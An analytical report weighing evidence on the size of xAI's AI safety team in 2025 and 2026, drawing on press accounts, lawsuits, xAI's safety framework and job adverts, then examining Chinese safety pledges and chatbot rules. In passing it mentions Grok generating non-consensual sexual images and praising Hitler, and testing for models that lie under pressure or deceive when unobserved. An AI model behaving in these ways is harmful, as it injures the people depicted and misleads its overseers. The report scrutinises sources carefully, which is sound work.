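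xAI reportedly had 1,200 employees in March 2025, including people who worked mostly on X, according to *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder*. About 900 of them were "AI tutors", xAI's name for its data labellers. Three safety staff would have been 0.25% of the company, or 1% of the 300 people who were not tutors. xAI reportedly laid off about 500 tutors in September. If nothing else changed, the layoffs would have raised a six-person safety team's share of the company from 0.5% to almost 0.9%.

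### The departures

In late December 2025, X users discovered that they could tag Grok under someone's photo and ask it to undress the person. Hadas Gold reported for CNN that xAI's safety team, already small compared with its competitors', had lost several members in the weeks before (*Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, 2026).

According to the Post, a small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. The Post did not name them, but Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit*, an article on a little-known website, did. The names are probably right, because the three roles it lists fit the Post's description and it says that all three people announced their departures on X.

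| Announced | Person | Responsibility | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2025 | Vincent Stark | Head of product safety | None |
| Early December 2025 | Norman Mu | Post-training and reasoning safety | None |
| Early December 2025 | Alex Chen | Personality and model behaviour | None |
| 10 February 2026 | Jimmy Ba, co-founder | Research and safety | Time to "recalibrate" |

Mu and Chen had the jobs closest to alignment. After a model has learnt from a large amount of text, engineers use post-training to shape how it behaves, for instance what it refuses and whether it flatters the user. Chen's work on personality could have included a good deal of alignment or been mostly about making Grok funny.

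Intelligibberish concludes that the December departures "weren't coincidental", since Musk had told staff at a meeting that he was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator. But it dates the departures only to "around that time" and says none of the three gave a reason. One of Gold's sources also said Musk had pushed back against guardrails inside the company. The three may have left in protest, but they could also have been pushed out or found better jobs.

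Ba's departure is harder to interpret as a loss of safety staff. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) describes him as the co-founder who led both research and safety, so a count of people who work mainly on safety would not include him. He thanked Musk when he left and promised to remain "a friend of the team".

Many people with no safety role were leaving too. Another co-founder, Tony Wu, announced his departure just before Ba, and at least six other researchers left within a few weeks. By June, according to The Decoder, all the co-founders had left. The loss of several safety leaders in about ten weeks is therefore weaker evidence of a dispute over safety than it would be at a stable company.

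### Whether two or three can also be six

The two headcounts can both be correct. "Most of 2025" could mean only about seven months, so a team of two or three in the summer could have grown to six by December. None of the reports describes such hiring, but CNN's account gives this explanation some indirect support. A team of two or three could hardly have survived losing the "several" members CNN mentions, yet the Post described xAI in February as recruiting more people to its AI safety team. Whichever group CNN meant, it probably had more than three members by December.

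The two sources may also have counted different people as part of the team. The Post treats the AI safety team and the senior leaders as separate groups. A team of two or three plus the three leaders who left makes five or six people, close to The Information's figure. If the leader responsible for AI safety was already one of the two or three, the total is four or five. The similarity to The Information's figure could be a coincidence, since neither Korean summary specifies who was included in the six.

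Alternatively, one of the figures may be wrong. People misremember the size of teams they left months ago, and someone who knew the colleagues working on cyberweapons might not have known the one working on biological weapons. An error of three people could double the count at xAI, though it would hardly matter at a lab with a safety team of 60.

The accounts seem most likely to differ because they counted different people as part of the team. xAI had divided its safety duties among several leaders, and journalists used "safety team" loosely, but this evidence is circumstantial. On any of these explanations, the team still had fewer than ten people at the end of 2025.

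### A shrinking team that was hiring

The Post reported that after the scandal, xAI pushed to recruit for its AI safety team and advertised new safety jobs. Less than five months later, The Information reported that the team had shrunk.

These reports are also compatible. If the six included the three leaders who left in December, three people remained, and xAI could have hired two more and still had a smaller team in June than before the departures. If the count of six dates from after the departures, xAI must have lost more safety staff than it hired in the first half of 2026.

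Some recruits may also have gone into trust and safety work rather than work to guard against cyberweapons. The Post quotes an advert for a "member of the technical staff focused on safety" whose duties included building models that detect abuse, spam and threats to child safety.

No later headcount had become public by December 2026. The closest evidence is from November, when The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that the company had laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. They made up most of the team behind the product that caused the scandal. It is unclear how many of them had worked on its safeguards.

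Nor has xAI published a figure of its own. Musk's answer to the criticism, that safety is everyone's job, does not include one.

### "A dead org"

The harshest descriptions of safety work at xAI appeared in The Verge on 13 February 2026, three days after Ba's announcement. For *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, Field (2026) spoke to two anonymous former employees.

The first former employee, who had left earlier that year, said Grok had turned towards sexual content partly because of "the safety team being let go". He said little or no safety review of the models remained apart from basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse imagery. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. The second, who had left before the reorganisation Musk announced that week, said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in the image model or the chatbot. He said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged"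 because Musk saw safety as a form of censorship.

Taken literally, "let go" means that xAI had dismissed the team, which is hard to reconcile with the other reports. Less than two weeks earlier, the Post had reported that xAI was recruiting for the team, and "shrunk further" would be an odd way to describe a team that no longer existed in June. Perhaps xAI dismissed the remaining staff and started again with new people, or the former employee may have been speaking loosely about the December departures.

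The second man's "zero" is an exaggeration if the first man was right about the basic filters. X had also announced in January that it would block some edits to images of real people where the law forbids them. Both men were probably describing how little safety mattered at xAI, which could be true whatever the size of its safety team.

Their remarks on how xAI released products are more useful than the slogans. The second source said that engineers put their work straight into production and that for a long time no human reviewed it first. The first said that staff made many release decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. If both accounts are accurate, xAI had no regular step before a launch at which a safety researcher could present a worrying test result, and adding ten researchers would not have created one. The researcher would have had to object in front of the whole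 company and its owner.

Field also noted that the new organisation chart Musk shared did not mention a safety team. It split xAI into four divisions: the main Grok model and voice; coding; image and video; and Macrohard, a project that aims to imitate whole companies in software. This is weak evidence that the team was gone, since a handful of people could easily work inside the Grok group without appearing on the chart. But it does suggest that safety had no division head to represent it.

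### X's trust and safety engineers

X has also cut safety staff, and those cuts are easy to confuse with the losses at xAI. After xAI bought X in March 2025, Theo Wayt reported in *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk's Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok*, an article in The Information, that X had just laid off half of the engineers who built and ran its systems against spam, influence campaigns and illegal content. His sources were two people with direct knowledge. The team had fewer than 20 people before those layoffs, he wrote, down from more than 100 before Musk bought X in 2022.

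That leaves fewer than ten engineers at X. They did trust and safety work, not frontier safety, and are a different team from xAI's "about six", though the numbers are similar. The fall from over 100 also began in 2022, before xAI existed, so it doesn't measure what xAI did to its own safety team. The number excludes the human moderators who review posts.

The Independent's *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn* conflates the two. It summarises the Post's investigation as finding that the pornography overwhelmed "xAI's content moderators", whose numbers Musk had cut when he took over Twitter, and that xAI's "entire safety team" had two or three members. The Post gave that figure for one team with a specific task, and described the leaders of product safety and model behaviour separately.

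According to the Post, safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people said those teams struggled to work out which xAI team to contact with their concerns.

This mattered because X could not solve the problem with its usual tools. Its filters typically caught child sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, but a picture that Grok had just made or altered might not match any of them. It was more reliable to stop Grok from making the picture, which was up to xAI.

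The confusion over whom to contact is consistent with a tiny safety team that mainly worked on something else, but it doesn't prove that xAI had one, because employees at large companies also sometimes don't know which department to contact. It does suggest that nobody at xAI had made clear to the employees most likely to notice sexual images who was responsible for handling them.

### How good the witnesses are

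Two people gave the Post its figure, two spoke to The Verge, two gave The Information its traffic estimate, and one described Musk's attitude to guardrails to CNN. That makes seven insiders if none of them spoke to more than one newsroom, but there could be as few as two. Overlap is plausible because reporters looking for disillusioned xAI staff in early 2026 were probably contacting the same circle. Whoever supplied the figure of six may be one of these people or someone else.

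The Post's two sources for the headcount may not have worked at xAI. The newspaper drew on more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and several people familiar with Musk's thinking, and it attributes the headcount only to "two of the people". A former member of the safety team would know its exact size, but someone from X who struggled to find the right contact could only have guessed. The Post had documents for some of its other findings, including a waiver that asked staff to accept work with disturbing material, but it does not cite one for the headcount.

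Field's sources are somewhat better placed to know, because both had worked at xAI, but she does not say whether either worked on safety. Much of what they told her was about a different complaint, that xAI was always catching up with OpenAI. Someone who left because the work was dull could have repeated what colleagues said about the safety team without ever having dealt with it.

Other outlets also tend to overstate the number of witnesses when they repeat the story. Futurism wrote that "several" former staff had spoken to The Verge about their frustration with xAI's ethics and progress, although only two anonymous sources made those complaints in Field's article. The Independent wrote that the Post's investigation drew on at least seven anonymous former employees, but the Post had granted anonymity to only some of its sources.

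Former employees may have a grudge or a financial interest in a legal case. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, an AI engineer, is suing xAI over his dismissal in September 2025, which he says followed his repeated complaints about Grok's safety. There is no sign that he was a source for either headcount. Other former staff have reasons to keep quiet. Field noted that xAI's shareholders reportedly received $250 billion in new shares when SpaceX bought the company. Former employees who still hold some of these shares could lose money if the bad publicity continues, and some may hope to work for Musk again.

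xAI's safety team probably had fewer than ten people throughout 2025. Accounts reported by several newsrooms support this, and the December departures were public. The exact number is much less certain. A lawsuit that repeats the Post's figure is not independent evidence for it, and neither is a more general allegation such as New Mexico's, reported in MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), that warnings from staff were ignored.

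Musk and xAI did not answer the Post's detailed request for comment, and X did not answer a separate one. xAI's silence is weak evidence that the Post's figure was correct. A company with 50 safety researchers could easily have disputed the figure, but xAI also ignored Olson's emails about staffing and did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about the departures.

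## Court filings, policies and job adverts about safety work at xAI

The most informative document on xAI's safety staff is a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who spent his last two months at the company on its AI safety team. He names one colleague on the team and mentions others, but gives no headcount. Oregon and Virginia reportedly give one in their own lawsuits, though they probably took it from the Washington Post. xAI's safety framework and job adverts describe duties but not how many people carry them out.

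### Devin Kim's complaint

Kim's allegations come from *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which the law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed for him in a California court on 9 June. He joined xAI in April 2024, when it had around 30 employees. Most of his work had little to do with safety. He built the platform that xAI's labellers used to produce training data, and in December 2024 the company promoted him to lead research tools under the co-founder Jimmy Ba.

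Kim says he used the promotion to press for safety work, and he lists a series of warnings and proposals.

- In December 2024, after the release of an image generator, he complained to Ba and to Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that safety had too few resources.
- In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give people usable help with bombs or biological weapons.
- In June he and Hendrycks began a study of Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups.
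- In July he proposed stronger tests of biological risk and more training to make Grok refuse dangerous questions.

That same July, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim then moved full-time to the AI safety team, where he helped collect data on catastrophic risks, which is frontier safety work, and continued the bias study, which is responsible AI work. So by his own account, he did not work mainly on alignment, although some of his colleagues may have.

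His wording suggests only a minimum size for the team. In August he sent his findings to Alex Pan, "a member of the AI safety team", and presented them to "other members" of it. Read literally, the plural means at least two people besides Kim, which makes a minimum of three in total if Pan was one of them and four if he was not. Three would fit the Post's "two or three" for most of 2025, particularly as Kim's transfer added one person halfway through the year. But lawyers do not choose a plural to give a headcount, and this one would fit a team of ten just as well.

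Kim also alleges that after his dismissal "most of the safety team left xAI". He gives no dates or numbers, so "most" could mean two people from a team of three or four from a team of six. His lawyers filed the complaint 16 days before The Information reported that the team had shrunk, so the claim did not come from that article, but it could have come from earlier reports by CNN or the Post. Kim saw the team first-hand in August 2025, but he probably learned of the later departures second-hand because he had already left.

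Ba fired Kim on 15 September 2025, the week Kim planned to present his work to xAI's leaders. According to Kim, Ba said the safety project was "not working out". Kim put Hendrycks on the phone, and Hendrycks objected that there were no grounds for dismissal. Kim also says Ba had called AI safety "useless" and had indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than a weak one.

If that is accurate, it matters more than whether the team had three members or six, because Ba was the co-founder in charge of both research and safety. A larger team would still have needed his approval for its proposals.

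The complaint is fairly favourable to Musk. Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing and had to intervene in August 2025 when Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests required by EU rules. Former employees, however, had told reporters that Musk resisted guardrails. Both accounts could be true if Musk wanted tests for weapons and legal compliance but disliked limits on what Grok could say or draw.

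Kim has reasons to present the story in his own favour. He wants damages, partly for shares he says he lost by being fired before they vested. The Center for AI Safety named him its president the week before he sued, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Hendrycks, his most important witness, is a director of that nonprofit and so is now a colleague. The complaint also bears his lawyers' names and includes no sworn statement from him. But unlike the anonymous sources, Kim has put his name to his account and can be questioned under oath by xAI's lawyers.

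xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* also found no formal comment from either company. No court has yet tested the allegations, as far as public reports show.

### The states' "two or three"

Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 over sexualised images from Grok. Their lawsuits also allege that the team testing Grok's safeguards "was reduced to two or three members", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*.

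This is probably not official confirmation of the Post's figure. Both lawsuits draw heavily on investigative reporting by news outlets, according to *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot harmed consumers, AGs argue*, an Associated Press report reposted by HeadTopics. The Post had published the same range nine months earlier, and IBTimes UK gives no other origin for it. The Post is therefore the likeliest source, but the match doesn't prove that the states relied on it.

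Oregon and Virginia also do not count as two sources. Oregon filed its lawsuit "in collaboration with" Virginia's attorney general, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's announcement, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026).

If the Post's two sources misremembered, any state lawyer who relied on the Post has repeated their mistake.

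The figure has also changed as others repeated it. A letter about xAI's safety record, quoted on the advocacy group Encode's website, cites the Post too but gives a different date.

| Where the figure appears | Group described | Date or change |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, February 2026 | AI safety team, meant to prevent major harms | For most of 2025 |
| Letter quoted by Encode | People working on safety | As of January |
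| State lawsuits, as IBTimes UK describes them | Team testing Grok's safeguards | Reduced to this size, no date given |

The Post described a team that was small for most of a year, whereas "reduced" implies that it had once been larger. "As of January" moves the figure to after the December 2025 departures, when the team may have been smaller still. Loose paraphrase is the simplest explanation for both changes, but if the states have their own evidence of a cut, "reduced" would be new information.

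The states would be a second source if they had interviewed xAI's safety staff or obtained its personnel records. Some of their evidence seems to go beyond what newspapers have reported. Oregon alleges that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI sent to the national clearing house for missing and exploited children were initially usable, because the rest lacked basic details such as a location. That suggests serious trouble in xAI's trust and safety work, but it doesn't bear directly on alignment. The lawsuits may eventually produce a better headcount than any newspaper could. If they go ahead, the companies will have to respond to the allegation, and the states can ask the court to order the companies to hand over staff lists.

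The companies have not said so far how many people work on safety. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* quotes a statement from xAI, by then renamed, saying it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" misused the image tool. X's Safety account blamed users who broke its rules, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The company also told IBTimes UK that automated classifiers screen both requests and finished images. Such classifiers can check millions of images with very few staff, so the reply is compatible with a safety team of almost any size.

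New Mexico sued xAI and Musk personally on 1 December. The state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI that Grok tended to make sexual images of children and adults, sometimes without being asked, and that the company's leaders dismissed or ignored the warnings, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026). Musk had said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026).

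If New Mexico's allegations are true, xAI had people who noticed the problem, but its managers would not act on it. The employees could have been moderators, engineers or labellers, and the testers may not have been employees. Neither Infobae nor Anews reports a headcount from the lawsuit.

### The safety framework

xAI's Frontier AI Framework (2025), last updated on 30 December 2025, sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models and covers malicious use and loss of control. xAI says it complies with California's law on frontier AI.

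xAI assigns risks to "risk owners", who are supposed to reduce them, carry out periodic audits and watch for serious incidents. It does not name the risk owners or say how many there are, and one could be a full-time safety researcher or a product manager with many other duties. The company makes no promise about the number of safety staff or their funding.

The framework is just as vague about who can stop a release. xAI says it reviews test results before deployment and will "balance various factors" in deciding, and that a model's benefits may outweigh a risk found in testing. It also says it may temporarily shut down a running system that would make a catastrophe more likely. In each case, xAI identifies the decision-maker only as "we", whereas Meta's reports give the job titles of the people who decide on a model's risk level.

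xAI does set two numerical limits for releasing a model. One is for frontier safety: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The other is closer to alignment. It uses MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. xAI accepts a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2, so a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass.

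A very small team could probably manage this programme. Most of the tests xAI lists are public, so its engineers can run them instead of designing new ones. Outside specialists, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, helped identify the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that Grok should not assist. xAI also looks for warnings in how people use Grok on X and what they say about it.

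xAI's framework refers to "incidental alignment resulting from post-training", meaning that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without safety-specific training data. xAI may therefore have less reason to hire people to work on alignment. But it also says it trains its models to be honest and is developing ways to train them to resist manipulation, so some staff must do this work, even if it isn't their main job.

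### Policy and practice

xAI's record before and after it updated the framework gives reasons to doubt how closely it follows such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had joined other developers in promising openness about their models' capabilities and risk assessments. It then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and did not answer questions about whether one existed, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported eight days after the launch. The card came out in August, more than a month after the model.

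xAI may have tested the model even though the card was missing. Hendrycks said at the time that xAI had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Kim's complaint gives his claim some support, because Kim asked that month for "stronger" tests of biological risk, which suggests that weaker ones already existed. However, the two men worked together closely, so their accounts are not fully independent. The card may have been delayed partly because the team had only two or three people, who would probably have had to both run the tests and write them up. It is equally possible that xAI's leaders did not care whether the card was ready. Kim says Ba resisted guardrails for the same release.

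The framework's promise of reviews before deployment also conflicts with what former employees told The Verge in February 2026, six weeks after the update. They said that engineers put work straight into production and that release decisions were made in a company-wide group chat. xAI may have reserved formal reviews for major models, or the former employees may have been describing the months before the update. If neither is true, xAI mostly did not carry out the reviews it had promised.

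xAI's instructions to Grok show how much depends on who does the safety work. The company lists system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question, among its safeguards. Virginia alleges that the published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean underage. A prompt can loosen a model's behaviour as easily as restrain it, so "system prompts" on a list of safeguards is worth little without knowing who writes them and who checks them.

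xAI also lets staff report breaches of the framework anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. That would have been of limited use to Kim even if it had existed when he was fired. He had complained openly to his own boss, and in a team of three or four it would not take long to guess who had sent an anonymous report.

### The job adverts

xAI's adverts use the language of AI safety for very different jobs. In xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, an undated advert for a post in Bastrop, Texas, the successful candidate would lead analysts who enforce the company's terms of service. The team acts on content that breaks the rules, processes appeals, and labels data that helps Grok do the same. The job comes with weekend shifts and exposure to violent and pornographic material, and xAI prefers people who have managed trust and safety teams at a social media company.

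The manager's job is trust and safety work with some data labelling, but xAI says the manager will help by "minimizing existential risks", and the duties include work on data that reinforces its "ethical alignment". Anyone counting alignment jobs by searching adverts for the word "alignment" would therefore include this one by mistake.

Labelling jobs can mislead in the same way. In September 2025 xAI announced it was hiring "specialist AI tutors" in fields including finance, medicine and safety, according to Jacobs in *Elon Musk's xAI lays off 500 in overnight restructuring*. Tutors label data, so hiring them would not have added anyone whose main job was alignment. xAI posted the announcement on 13 September, two days before Ba fired Kim from the safety team. An outsider counting vacancies that week would have seen an apparent rise in safety staffing at xAI.

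Some posts might combine several kinds of work. Among its preferred skills, the Bastrop advert lists experience of attacking language models to find their weaknesses, which would also be useful in frontier safety. An alignment researcher might instead mainly build the "naturalistic evaluation environments" that xAI, according to its framework, is still developing to check whether a model deceives people when it does not detect that it is being tested. Neither the Bastrop advert nor the safety post quoted by the Washington Post lists this work as a duty. Two adverts are too few to show that xAI never recruits alignment researchers, and it could also hire them through a general advert for technical staff.

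### Shares of xAI's workforce

SpaceX planned to go public on 12 June 2026, three days after Kim sued. US disclosure rules generally require a company going public to report its number of employees where this is material to the business, but not the size of its AI safety team. SpaceX's total headcount would also be a poor basis for comparison with a few safety researchers, because it would include thousands of people who build rockets and satellites.

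The totals in the table come from press reports about xAI in 2025. Jacobs reports that the labelling team had more than 1,500 members at its peak and just over 1,000 on the evening of the September layoffs. In March 2025, xAI also had about 300 employees who were not labellers, and the last two rows assume that this number stayed the same. The percentages were calculated for this report, and no source reports them.

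| xAI's workforce in 2025 | Approximate total | Two people | Three people | Six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1,200 | 0.17% | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| At the labellers' peak | 1,800 | 0.11% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| After the September layoffs | 1,300 | 0.15% | 0.23% | 0.46% |

xAI had hired hundreds more labellers since the spring, so it still had more of them after the layoffs than in March. A safety team of six would therefore have been a little under 0.5% of the workforce in the autumn, about half the share calculated by subtracting the 500 people laid off from the March total.

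The labellers' team still included hundreds of experts in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). If even ten of them specialised in safety, they would probably have outnumbered the AI safety team.

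## Chinese pledges and rules that call for safety staff

In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies promised to set up safety teams or an equivalent. They included Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and a ByteDance subsidiary. Chinese rules also require companies to test a chatbot before they offer it to the public, which takes staff. But the pledge and the rules both use the word *anquan*, which can refer to political censorship as easily as to protection against dangerous AI. Neither has led to a published count of alignment staff.

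### One word, two teams

In Chinese AI policy, anquan (安全) covers the political acceptability of what a model writes as well as safety and security in the usual senses. One team at a company might ask its chatbot about the Tiananmen Square crackdown or the status of Taiwan to make sure that it refuses or gives the official line. Another might test whether the chatbot would help someone grow a dangerous virus. The company could truthfully call either one its "large-model anquan team".

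Suppose the first team has 30 people, the second has not yet hired anyone, and the company announces in Chinese that its anquan team has 30 members. A translator could reasonably write "a 30-person AI safety team", and an English reader who follows the debate about catastrophic risks would picture 30 people testing for bioweapons. "Security team" would also mislead, because it suggests people who keep hackers out, so the translator would need to describe the team's work.

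Official translators have used both "safety" and "security". In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) notes that the official English versions of some earlier documents had "security" instead. The newsletter ChinAI used both words when it translated a Chinese report under the title *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

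The term "alignment" is hardly more reliable. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu describes how Chinese developers fine-tune their models to follow "core socialist values", the party's official list, so that regulators will approve them. This is alignment only in the loosest sense, as with Meta's software for housing adverts. The engineers use ordinary alignment techniques but may never check whether the model deceives its testers.

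### The pledge of December 2024

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, drafted the pledge and published it through the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium for which it acts as secretariat. This account comes from CAICT's follow-up report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), which came out in January 2026. The pledge is voluntary, but companies had good reason to sign because a ministry was behind it.

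An unofficial English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the first 17 signatories by their legal names. They include Baidu, Huawei and Tencent as well as the five developers already mentioned. MiniMax appears as Shanghai Xiyu, and DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", a literal translation. Moonshot AI is not on the list. According to CAICT, there were 22 signatories by January 2026, and Moonshot may be one of the five that joined later.

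Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, signed the pledge, but the Seed division develops ByteDance's models. On a narrow reading, an anquan team at Volcano Engine would satisfy the pledge even if Seed had none.

The first commitment is the one about staff. In the English copy, companies promise to "establish safety teams or organizational structures", to designate a leader for AI safety and security, and to have specialised teams for risk assessment and governance. The Chinese wording is available in CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), an expanded version of the pledge from July 2025. (CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of research institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety.)

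| Version | Language | Start of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | English | "Establish safety teams or organizational structures" |
| July 2025 | English | "Establish security and safety teams or organizational structures" |
| July 2025 | Chinese | 设置安全团队或组织架构 ("set up an anquan team or organisational structure") |

The rest of the clause is nearly the same in both English versions, so the 2024 Chinese original probably had the same wording as the 2025 one. If so, the companies promised an *anquan* team both times, a term that covers both safety and security, and the 2024 English version conveyed only safety.

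The clause is weak in other ways too. A committee that meets monthly could count as an "organisational structure". The Chinese word for "team" does not distinguish singular from plural, so one team might be enough, even though the English version uses "teams". The clause sets no minimum size or budget, and it doesn't mention alignment.

The second commitment calls for "red-teaming experts" to test models before each release or update, particularly their general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and their performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could do all of this thoroughly without testing whether its models would help someone with weapons.

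### What the signatories reported

In July 2025, 18 companies published 43 examples of how they had carried out the pledge, according to CAICT. In some examples, the company described how it had organised its anquan team. CAICT does not give a headcount for any of these teams.

If all 18 companies had given at least one example for each of the six commitments, there would be at least 108 examples. The companies published well under half that number, but CAICT calls the examples "typical", so they may have done more than they described. No one seems to have checked the claims. CAICT writes that future testing could help ensure that companies' disclosures are true.

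CAICT reports that Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI anquan. Both companies helped CAICT with the report, so this claim is closer to a company statement than to an independent finding.

CAICT is more candid about how much influence such staff have. It reports that in large companies AI anquan usually belongs to one business department, although the work also involves IT, research and legal staff elsewhere. It describes this as a small department struggling to move a large group. Meta's old Responsible AI team had a similar problem. Because anquan usually belongs to one department, a large company's anquan team may be small even if the company takes the pledge seriously.

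CAICT cites Alibaba as an example of how a company should set its basic red lines. Alibaba's rules cover personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. CAICT's example of how a company should handle frontier risks is OpenAI, and its examples of tests for deceptive models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and other Western organisations. CAICT organised the pledge, so it had a strong reason to cite a Chinese example for these topics if it knew of a good one, though it may simply have picked the best-known work.

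Outsiders also disagree about whether DeepSeek has stuck to the pledge. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments, the July 2025 version. A reader commenting below the article called this misleading, saying that the new version was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had disclosed that same month how it was carrying out the first version.

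CAICT launched the July version with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutions. The published text does not list any companies, so DeepSeek's absence is poor evidence that it had backed out. CAICT's report confirms that companies made disclosures in July, but not that DeepSeek took part.

### The Seoul commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The others included OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached more Chinese companies beforehand.

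The web page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic AI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. Until then, Zhipu had been the only Chinese signatory. CAICT counted 20 signatories in September 2025, which matches the original 16 plus the four that joined in February. Unless a signatory had left and been replaced, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not signed by then.

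The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks that say when they might not release a model. This promise is more specific and easier to check than a promise to have a safety team. According to Elmgren and colleagues, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments by October 2025, and compliance among the other signatories was uneven.

Even without a framework, Zhipu and MiniMax may each have had a few people who worked on frontier safety and tested models. A published framework would at least have shown which tests staff had to run.

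### Work that the rules create

Chinese developers can't legally launch a public chatbot without government approval, which gives them a stronger reason to hire anquan staff than any pledge does. The Interim Measures of July 2023 require developers to register public chatbots and image generators. Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024, including 238 registered that year.

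To register a model, a company tests it against a bank of questions about listed risks, then gives regulators access to verify the results before launch. Both the provincial and the national internet authorities must approve. The tests focus on discrimination, commercial violations and content that violates core socialist values.

The Cyberspace Administration of China released the current technical standard in March 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, the standard requires a company to have at least 2,000 test questions that cover every language and type of output its service offers, and to update them at least once a month. The standard also lists 31 risks. Some match international concerns, but those at the top of the list are political, such as "undermining national unity and social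 stability".

Companies also filter keywords. According to Yu, if a question or answer contains a banned term, such as the name of a party leader, the user has to restart the conversation. Someone has to keep updating the list of terms as new scandals and nicknames appear.

| Duty | Figure | Likely staff |
|---|---|---|
| Test and register a service before launch | 302 systems registered by the end of 2024 | Testers, lawyers, compliance staff |
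| Keep a bank of test questions | At least 2,000, updated at least monthly | Question writers and reviewers |
| Filter keywords | Size of the list unconfirmed | Editors and engineers |
| Monitor content | Number of monitors unconfirmed | Content monitors |

The standard reportedly also requires a minimum number of keywords and enough content monitors for the size of the service. Neither Concordia AI nor China Media Project mentions these two requirements, so they are less certain than the rule on test questions.

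The question bank alone would probably need only a handful of people for a single chatbot, including those who judge the model's answers, even if more languages and image or video output added to the work. If one person can write and check 40 questions a day, 2,000 questions take 50 working days, and replacing a tenth of them takes five working days each month.

If the number of content monitors really does have to match the size of the service, a chatbot with 100 million users might need hundreds of them, or far fewer if the regulator accepts software that screens most conversations. An outsider could not calculate a headcount from the phrase "matched to the size of the service" because it specifies no ratio.

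Citing DeepSeek's technical report, Yu reported in early 2024 that the company had set up a group of 20 people to write test cases for various safety categories. The group varied the wording of each question so that a user could not trick the model simply by rephrasing. Yu also notes that DeepSeek's safety data covered "various sensitive topics".

DeepSeek, a fairly small developer, could find 20 people for this kind of work when it needed them, but counting them as 20 alignment researchers would be a mistake. They could have been full-time staff, or engineers and contractors who wrote questions for a month. Some of their questions may have been about weapons and others about Taiwan, and the group may have changed completely since.

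Chinese developers may therefore have many compliance staff, especially Alibaba and ByteDance, which run huge platforms. Their alignment staff have not been counted. A company could meet every requirement described here without employing any alignment researchers, and regulators might not ask about them if it employed 50.

### Loss of control in the newer documents

Chinese policy documents discuss the risks that frontier safety staff work on. In September 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a governance framework that covers loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks. The English text, released by the European standards project SESEC as *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), has separate guidelines for model developers, service providers and users. The framework is not a formal standard.

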